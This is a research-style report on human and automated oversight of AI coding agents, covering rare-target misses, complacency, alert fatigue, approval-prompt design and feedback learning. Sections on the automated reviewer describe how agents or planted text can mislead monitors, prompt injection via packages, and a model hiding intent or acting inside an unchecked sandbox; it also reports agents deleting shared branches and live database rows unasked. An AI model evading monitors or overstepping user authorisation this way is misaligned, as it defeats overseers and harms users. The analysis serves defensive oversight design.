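People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also show this effect. It extends to text as well. In a simulated inbox of 300 emails, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages.

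Part of the explanation is that a higher threshold makes sense when danger is rare. An operator who wants to minimise total cost should refuse a command only if

how much likelier the evidence is under danger than under safety > (safe commands / dangerous commands) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a missed danger).

With 10 dangerous commands in 10,000, the first ratio on the right is 999. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the two ratios nearly cancel, and the operator should refuse on fairly weak evidence. If approving a bad command has almost no consequences for the operator, only overwhelming evidence justifies a refusal. This is one reason to suspect that Anthropic's testers were more permissive than developers with something to lose would be. The finding that motivation reduces the rare-target effect supports this suspicion.

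*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers became much more inclined to answer "no target" (their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell whether a target was present (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and the researchers could analyse fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

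The shift was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. If almost every search is empty, this feedback mostly confirms that "no target" was correct. Something similar may happen to a developer who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong. But rarity can have the opposite effect. In some tasks where people classify one item at a time without feedback, they broaden what they count as a target as targets become scarce. Approval prompts resemble both situations, so results from visual search don't show whether rare errors will make developers more or less likely to object to a command.

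Mind wandering may explain some of the misses otherwise attributed to the rarity of errors. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, including the target's rarity did little to improve most of their predictions of accuracy. They still think rarity probably has some direct effect, because the competing statistical models fitted almost equally well.

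Mind wandering was associated with more misses and more false alarms. In signal detection terms, this is a loss of sensitivity, since a stricter criterion for reporting a target would have reduced false alarms. The participants received no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller shifts in criterion without feedback, so both results may be correct for different situations.

### Vigilance and complacency

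Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, after which the rate nearly levelled off. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on this work to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That claim is somewhat stronger than Mackworth's figures support, since his participants still caught almost three-quarters of the signals at the end of two hours. Bainbridge adds that making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

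In Mackworth's vigilance experiment, the pointer's double step lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, by contrast, stays in view until the examiner moves on. An approval prompt also stays in view until the operator moves on, so the classic vigilance experiments more closely resemble watching an agent's output scroll past than answering its prompts.

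Complacency means checking an automated system less because it seems to be working. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse than the other group at noticing malfunctions the software had missed.

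When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they did it very well, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment came from dividing attention between tasks, as many developers do while an agent runs. They may be capable of checking the agent but reasonably decide to focus on other work. If failures are extremely rare, they have little chance to learn that this was a mistake.

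Complacency and distraction are also different. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. If people's minds wandered only because they trusted the automation, less reliable automation should have held their attention better.

### Too much work and too little

Overload is easy to see in coding. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. More than half found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Operators this overloaded have to skip something, and they are likely to skip checking approval prompts, because those prompts block progress.

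Having too little to do can also impair review. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* found that a fully automated interface steadily lowered controllers' vigilance and made them more frustrated and more prone to think about other things. The study was preliminary, but it illustrates why operators who receive half as many requests may not review each one twice as carefully.

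"Underload" can be a misleading name for this condition, because a person with little to do may still find it exhausting. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) makes this argument and reviews studies in which people rated the workload of watching for rare signals as high.

### Losing track and losing skill

Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no such preparation and must make decisions with minimal information.

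Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that gives rule-based advice, sometimes failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after a failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* describes the wider result as a reduced ability to detect a system's errors and to take over from it.

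For coding agents, the safety of a command often depends on earlier events. For example, "npm run build" may be harmless at first but dangerous after the agent edits the build script. A developer who wrote the script would know what it does, but one who has been approving an agent's edits may not, even if they read the latest approval prompt carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Relying on the plan saves effort but fails when the agent departs from it.

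Loss of skill takes longer and is harder to reverse. Bainbridge noted that experienced plant operators reach a new setting smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. This skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Yet operators need unusual skill when they take over, because something has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called perhaps the final irony.

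The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is a well-known but ambiguous example of operators losing manual skill through automation. The automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes that investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes, which is partly a failure to teach the skill in the first place.

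Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they often had trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Reviewing an agent's work relies on cognitive skills of this kind.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

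Bainbridge also describes a problem that practice cannot solve. Engineers often automate a decision because a computer can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person. The operator then has to check decisions they could not have made as well themselves, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

### Measuring workload

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those the person considers most important. People rate the whole session from memory, so a brief overload may disappear in the average. The score also measures how hard the work felt rather than how well the person did it, so someone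 who approves everything without reading could truthfully report a light workload. Experimenters therefore often pair it with a performance test. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for example, also had 120 people look for automation failures in a flight simulation.

A single question about overall workload can fail to show how demanding supervision is. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents said both. Agents may well remove more work than they create while making the remaining work harder.

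Response time, the delay between a request and its answer, is easy to record automatically. An answer that arrives faster than anyone could read the prompt is good evidence that nobody read it. Other response times are harder to interpret. Experts can recognise a routine command at a glance, and a slow answer may mean only that the person was away from the desk. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, when people's minds were wandering, they took slightly longer to decide correctly that a display had no target.

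A team's workload is usually measured by the share of time its operators are busy, which was 83% for the six operators in the earlier fleet example. This figure helps a manager predict queues, but it doesn't distinguish a simple request from a baffling one that takes just as long. It also counts the minutes between requests as rest, although the operator may spend them trying to remember what the last robot was doing or watching for the next problem.

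### Alert fatigue in medicine

Clinical alerts are the best-studied parallel to approval prompts. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or a duplicate prescription, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the early research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

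Many of those overrides were probably correct. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%. The researchers judged 53% of a sample of overrides to be appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts, which is a serious failure rate but only about half the override rate.

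In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test two explanations of alert fatigue. One was overload, and the other was desensitisation, in which people gradually stop responding to an alert because they have seen it often. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same appointment. They were also less likely to accept reminders when a larger share of the reminders were repeats about the same patient.

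But workload, measured by numbers of appointments and patients, made no clear difference. Responses to newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, as they would have if clinicians were becoming desensitised. These results fit a shortage of attention within an appointment better than general fatigue. The study could not test this directly, because clinicians saw different patients and the alerts were not randomly assigned.

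Anthropic's records give another reason to doubt that people become unable to refuse. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This shows that many people who approve almost every command still push back when a request concerns something they understand and care about. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the difference doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

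## Designing approval so that people still review

Claude Code users push back on plans far more often than on single commands, so how often people object depends on what they are judging. Designers control much of that, since they decide which actions need approval, how much work one approval covers, what the reviewer sees, what happens if nobody answers, and whether a mistake can be reversed.

### Which actions need approval

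Needless approval prompts use up attention that reviewers may need for a dangerous action later, so coding agents run most actions without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit permitted folders and run local commands but cannot use the network. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use: of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a person.

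OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar rule for network access. Codex can reach expected destinations but not unwanted ones. It needs approval for unfamiliar ones, so people decide only the cases that nobody could settle in advance.

If too many requests remain, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises adding narrow exceptions, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. An exception for all commands starting with `python` would let any Python program run without approval, including one that deletes files or uploads passwords.

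Users who are tired of prompts write rules to skip them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python that allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. A product that asks too often can therefore have less human control than one that asks only about a few important actions.

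### Commands, plans and finished batches

In Plan Mode, Claude Code explores the code and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can approve the plan and leave later checks to software, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning and say what to change.

The last option is the usual way to ask for a revision, so the 39% of plans that users reject probably include many safe ones. Users may also choose Plan Mode for the work they have the most opinions about.

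Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans contain a dangerous step, and users reject 390 plans for reasons unrelated to danger. On average, they will reject about four of the dangerous plans by chance. Their catch rate would be 39%, almost three times that of Anthropic's paid testers, even though they noticed no danger. A fair comparison would plant dangerous steps in both plans and single commands, but Anthropic's experiment covered only commands.

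A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't. But approving a plan means approving many actions the user hasn't seen, and the agent may depart from the plan, so the individual actions still need some check.

People can also review finished work in a batch. In one Claude Code mode, the agent edits files freely and the developer reviews all the changes together later. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and in the morning found three pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that someone can review before they join the shared code. Reviewers see related edits side by side and can choose a time when they are alert.

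A batch can still be too large to read properly, and most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they could not keep up line by line. Batch review also comes too late to stop anything the agent has already done outside the code, such as sending an email.

### What the reviewer sees

The description in a Claude Code approval prompt helps people who can't read shell commands, but it is also the agent's own account of what it is doing.

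When software does the reviewing, Anthropic withholds the agent's account of its own actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, its descriptions of commands or the output of its tools. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise persuade the reviewer with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier." Tool output is withheld because text planted in a file could also mislead the reviewer.

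In Anthropic's tests, showing the reviewer the agent's messages and tool outputs made it worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. A version shown only commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things users plainly asked for.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more information, including the agent's visible updates and tool outputs but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks. This should help it determine, for example, whose job the agent is about to cancel, but it also gives misleading text more ways to reach the reviewer.

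Neither company reports whether people judge commands better without the agent's description. Adding facts that the agent didn't write might be safer. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes, Claude Code now checks whether there are any and passes the result to the automated reviewer. A person deciding whether to approve the command would need the same information.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that extra explanation can backfire, because it may be wrong or may lead reviewers to settle on an opinion too early. They suggest occasionally asking reviewers questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on.

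### When nobody answers

If an action goes ahead when nobody answers the request, an operator who has gone to lunch has in effect approved it.

Claude Code sometimes asks multiple-choice questions during a task. It used to continue by default when nobody answered, but Anthropic changed the default, and it now waits unless the user sets a time limit. Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that some users still want a time limit because the agent otherwise does nothing until they return.

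A Cursor user pointed out a related problem in the forum thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*. When a question timed out, the software reported it to the model as skipped. The model couldn't distinguish a user who had declined to answer from one who was still thinking, and it carried on in both cases. Someone confirmed this in a reply and defended the default as best for most users.

When Codex's automated reviewer runs out of time, Codex tells the agent that the review timed out and that this alone doesn't show the action is unsafe. Claude Code denies an action if its reviewer returns no verdict. Denying the action is a sensible default for a coding agent, which can usually wait without doing harm. It would suit a driverless taxi less well, since waiting in the road can block an ambulance.

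### Actions that nobody can undo

Reviewing an action afterward is useful only if the damage can still be repaired, so irreversible actions most need approval in advance. Such actions may be rare. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If only those needed approval, a person would see eight prompts per 1,000 actions.

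A Claude model made these classifications from the context of each call, and it could not always tell real actions from tests. Reversibility also depends on circumstances. A deleted file is easy to restore if version control has a copy, but not if it held uncommitted work. A published password stays exposed even after someone deletes the post. Some reversible actions also cause serious harm, such as taking a company's website down for an hour.

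Claude Code uses a version of this principle. It lets the agent edit files inside the project because developers can inspect and reverse those edits later. By default, its automated reviewer blocks commands that would permanently destroy files that existed before the session and merges of pull requests that no human has approved.

### How supervision changes with experience

People also change their approval settings as they get used to an agent. In the February study, experienced users of Claude Code used full auto-approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more.

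The favourable reading is that people learn what the agent does well, stop approving routine steps, and step in when it matters. Anthropic supports this with figures from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. On this reading, fewer interventions are a good sign among staff, but so are more interruptions among users in general. Both could be true, since the measures differ, but a count of interventions is then weak evidence of how well people supervise.

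Complacency could also produce both changes, since people who stop checking prompts will notice more of the problems only after the work has started. The reasons for interrupting don't show which explanation is right. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. The typical turn, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to catch a bad command.

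Anthropic lists other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. To separate trust from complacency, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and measure what share of the agent's errors they caught before those errors did damage.

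Among Anthropic's other customers, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may check individual steps least on the tasks with the most room for error.

### The automated reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, software approves most actions. The user's own rules apply first. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project then pass without review. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.

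The classifier checks what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in the code), and it began deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so the classifier is designed to block this. A user can lift many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. For example, permission to force-push, which can overwrite shared history, must name the branch.

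The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking, and the actions it flags get a slower check with written reasoning. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its staff, where the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

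The later experiment with paid testers has no false-alarm rate, and the 0.4% figure partly makes up for that. Catching 83% with a 0.4% false-alarm rate corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.6, though the two figures come from different sets of actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

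Users may regain control after hours of paying little attention. They then have to judge an action that software has repeatedly flagged as suspicious, without having followed the work that led to it. Bainbridge described a very similar takeover problem in control rooms.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live customer database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

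This is hard to interpret because of how the sessions were selected. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if blocked commands in auto mode triggered flags without causing harm. The bias could equally be in the opposite direction, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. Users could also choose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the work they did.

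### Remedies for inattentive review

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep human reviewers engaged, but they did not test any of them. Some of these methods have stronger evidence than others.

One approach is to have people record their own decision before they see the machine's recommendation, which should stop the recommendation from shaping their judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two related designs in a 2021 experiment, in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. People accepted less wrong advice with these designs than when they were shown the advice and an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A developer could reasonably record a decision first for a plan or a production change, but not for hundreds of commands a day.

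Another remedy is to plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers also used planted errors, and it shows that the method can reveal poor review that isn't visible in approval rates. Each tester saw only one planted error, so the experiment doesn't show whether planting errors improves review.

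Planting fake dangerous commands among the approval requests might help reviewers catch real ones, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. If 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, adding 90 planted ones raises the share from 0.1% to about 1%. Reviewers then have 90 more prompts to check, and someone has to invent errors that they can't easily recognise as fakes. The software also has to make sure that an approved fake doesn't run.

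Managers would need many planted errors to judge one person, because someone who catches 5 of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Those responses are proportionate to such uncertain evidence, but dismissal would not be.

Breaks address fatigue, but they can't help much if reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Rotating reviewers between tasks, or between work with and without AI, may also help them keep their skills, but each handover puts someone in charge who hasn't followed the work so far.

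Separation of roles means that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from the approval. The user of a coding agent does benefit, because they want the task finished. A colleague would have less reason to hurry, but knows less about the task and has their own work to do. Trębacz and colleagues apply the same idea to software. An agent trained to complete tasks may treat approval as an obstacle, so OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent. They report how well that reviewer performs, but not how much the separation contributes to its performance.

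Companies can also monitor the reviewers, for instance by checking whether they spend less and less time on each request. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. Reviewers who know that fast approvals look bad can wait before approving.

### The dispute over replacing human review

The companies argue for automated review by comparing it with what users actually do, which is approve almost everything or turn the prompts off. OpenAI estimates that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than with manual approval. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went too far in pursuit of the user's goal.

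It also approves about 99% of the real requests it receives, which OpenAI presents as evidence of usability. Anthropic treats a similar approval rate among people, 97%, as a sign that many aren't reading what they approve. Neither rate measures how many dangerous actions get through.

Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes production changes. Some of the customers it presents as successes also review certain actions themselves. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies each action by hand when working on production systems, and that a manager at Garner Health doesn't let the agent message other people without approval.

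Mitchell and colleagues object to the idea that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that failures are inevitable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. Their catalogue does recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement. The disagreement is largely about who should decide the remaining cases, and whether people who rarely review anything will still be able to decide them.

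Simon Willison, an independent programmer, agreed on his blog in August 2026 that constant approval doesn't work, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a software package telling the agent to download a second, malicious package before running tests. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

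An outside company hired by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded against Anthropic's current models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer. The testers designed the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who targeted the current ones might succeed more often.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. They add that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

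### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education and policing. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or stop it.

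Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't require such approval, so monitoring with a working stop control could satisfy it in some settings. The article covers only high-risk systems, which usually won't include ordinary coding agents.

An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The oversight requirement itself did not change. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

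## What different kinds of feedback tell the system

An operator who examines an action carefully can pass on only as much of that judgement as the feedback channel allows.

### Five responses to one mistake

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to remove inactive accounts from a database, and the agent proposes a command that would delete every account. The developer could respond in at least five ways.

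| Response | What the system can infer | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "no" | This command was unacceptable at this moment | The reason, and what would have been acceptable |
| Picks another version over this one | The other version was better | How much better, which difference mattered, and whether either was good enough |
| Writes "this deletes everyone" | What is wrong | How to fix it, and whether the complaint applies to other requests |
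| Edits the command to select only inactive accounts | One right answer in this situation | Which other answers would also have been right, and which parts of the edit were only habit |
| Does nothing | Very little, unless the system knows the person's habits | Whether the person approved, disapproved or never looked |

Feedback to a robot can also be more specific than a complaint without being a full demonstration. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method in which a person indicates only the direction of a correction, such as more or less steering. This could suit someone who can see that a robot is turning too sharply but couldn't drive it well themselves.

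Yes-or-no answers carry especially little information when nearly all of them are yes. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. If people approve 97% of prompts, as Claude Code's users do, the average answer carries at most

0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 0.03 × log₂(1/0.03) ≈ 0.19 bits.

An approval carries only about 0.04 bits of information, and a refusal carries about 5. Refusals are therefore the most informative part of such a log, although some will be mistakes.

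More detailed feedback leads to better corrections. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to hard questions, such as leaving out the condition that limits a deletion to inactive accounts. A large and a small language model then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of simulated user feedback. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted error.

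| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even feedback that said only "wrong" helped, probably because it indicated that there was an error to find. But every answer in this test contained an error, so the results don't show how much a mistaken "wrong" would damage a correct answer.

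### What silence means

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person trains a software agent live with two buttons, one for good behavior and one for bad. A TAMER agent learns nothing when the trainer presses neither button, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

Silence can be informative if the system knows how a person usually gives feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, examined 227 sessions in which people trained a virtual agent. In 125 sessions, people usually rewarded correct actions but didn't respond to most incorrect ones. In 93, they usually responded to both. In 6, they mainly punished errors, and in 3, they rarely responded at all.

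Loftin and colleagues turned these habits into a probability model. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. They stay silent with probability μ₊ if the action seems correct to them and μ₋ if it seems incorrect. Then

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the agent thinks its action had a 50% chance of being correct, and the trainer misjudges 10% of actions. If the trainer usually praises good actions and ignores bad ones (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9), the trainer stays silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones. Silence therefore lowers the agent's estimate that the action was correct from 50% to 18%. If the trainer instead usually ignores good actions and criticizes bad ones, silence raises the estimate to 82%. If the trainer responds to 90% of both good and bad actions, silence leaves the estimate at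 50%.

The calculation works only while the operator's habit stays the same. If an operator who used to praise good actions stops because they are tired, a system that still relies on the old habit will wrongly treat their silence as criticism.

Another option is to tell people in advance what their silence will mean. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 people label moves in recorded games of Pac-Man as good or bad. On average, people were silent 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of them that silence would count as approval and the other half that it would count as criticism, and showed them mirror images of the same games.

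On one board, an agent that learned with the original labels averaged 462 points, compared with 426 for an agent with no teacher. Labels from the people whose silence meant criticism were almost as useful as the original ones (459), but labels from those whose silence meant approval were less useful (447). The pattern was the same on a second board. The approval group also had instructions to praise a move only when they were sure it was the best one, which may have deprived the agent of useful praise for moves that were good but not the best.

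### Which action a response refers to

People need at least 0.2 seconds to react to what they see, and a fast agent may have acted several more times by then. Working out which action a person's feedback refers to is called credit assignment.

TAMER divides the credit among recent actions using an assumed distribution of human reaction times. Each action's share is the probability that the person was reacting to something that happened during that action. Knox and Stone tested this on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If someone presses a button just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it is too recent. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

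In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) assumed that a trainer's feedback on a bowling video game came 0.2 to 4 seconds after the action it referred to. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent often scored higher than its trainers. A longer window allows for slow reactions, but it also applies the feedback to more actions that the trainer didn't mean.

Feedback that arrives at the end of a long task is hard to trace to a particular action. A developer who gives a thumbs-down after a session of 200 actions may object to only one of them. If training penalizes all 200 equally, it also discourages the 199 that were fine. Data from many sessions can eventually distinguish the bad action from the harmless ones, since harmless actions also appear in sessions that people liked. A comment that named the bad action would make most of that data unnecessary.

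### A judgement of the action or a comparison

TAMER treats each response as a judgement of the action itself. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the person would respond to action a in situation s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted response. The agent doesn't plan ahead, because the method assumes the person has already considered the action's later consequences.

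This lets an agent learn quickly. In Tetris, TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, while a method that learned without a trainer cleared 5. But other methods without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people also judge an action against the agent's earlier behaviour. Their participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route. On average, participants rewarded the first step of that route if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response was +9.8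 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

The researchers designed a method called COACH for feedback of this kind. It treats a response as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is what it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 10, 6 and 2. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +4. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, the middle action has an advantage of about −4. COACH makes an action more likely after a positive response and less likely after a negative one,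 so a trainer can first encourage the middle action and later discourage it.

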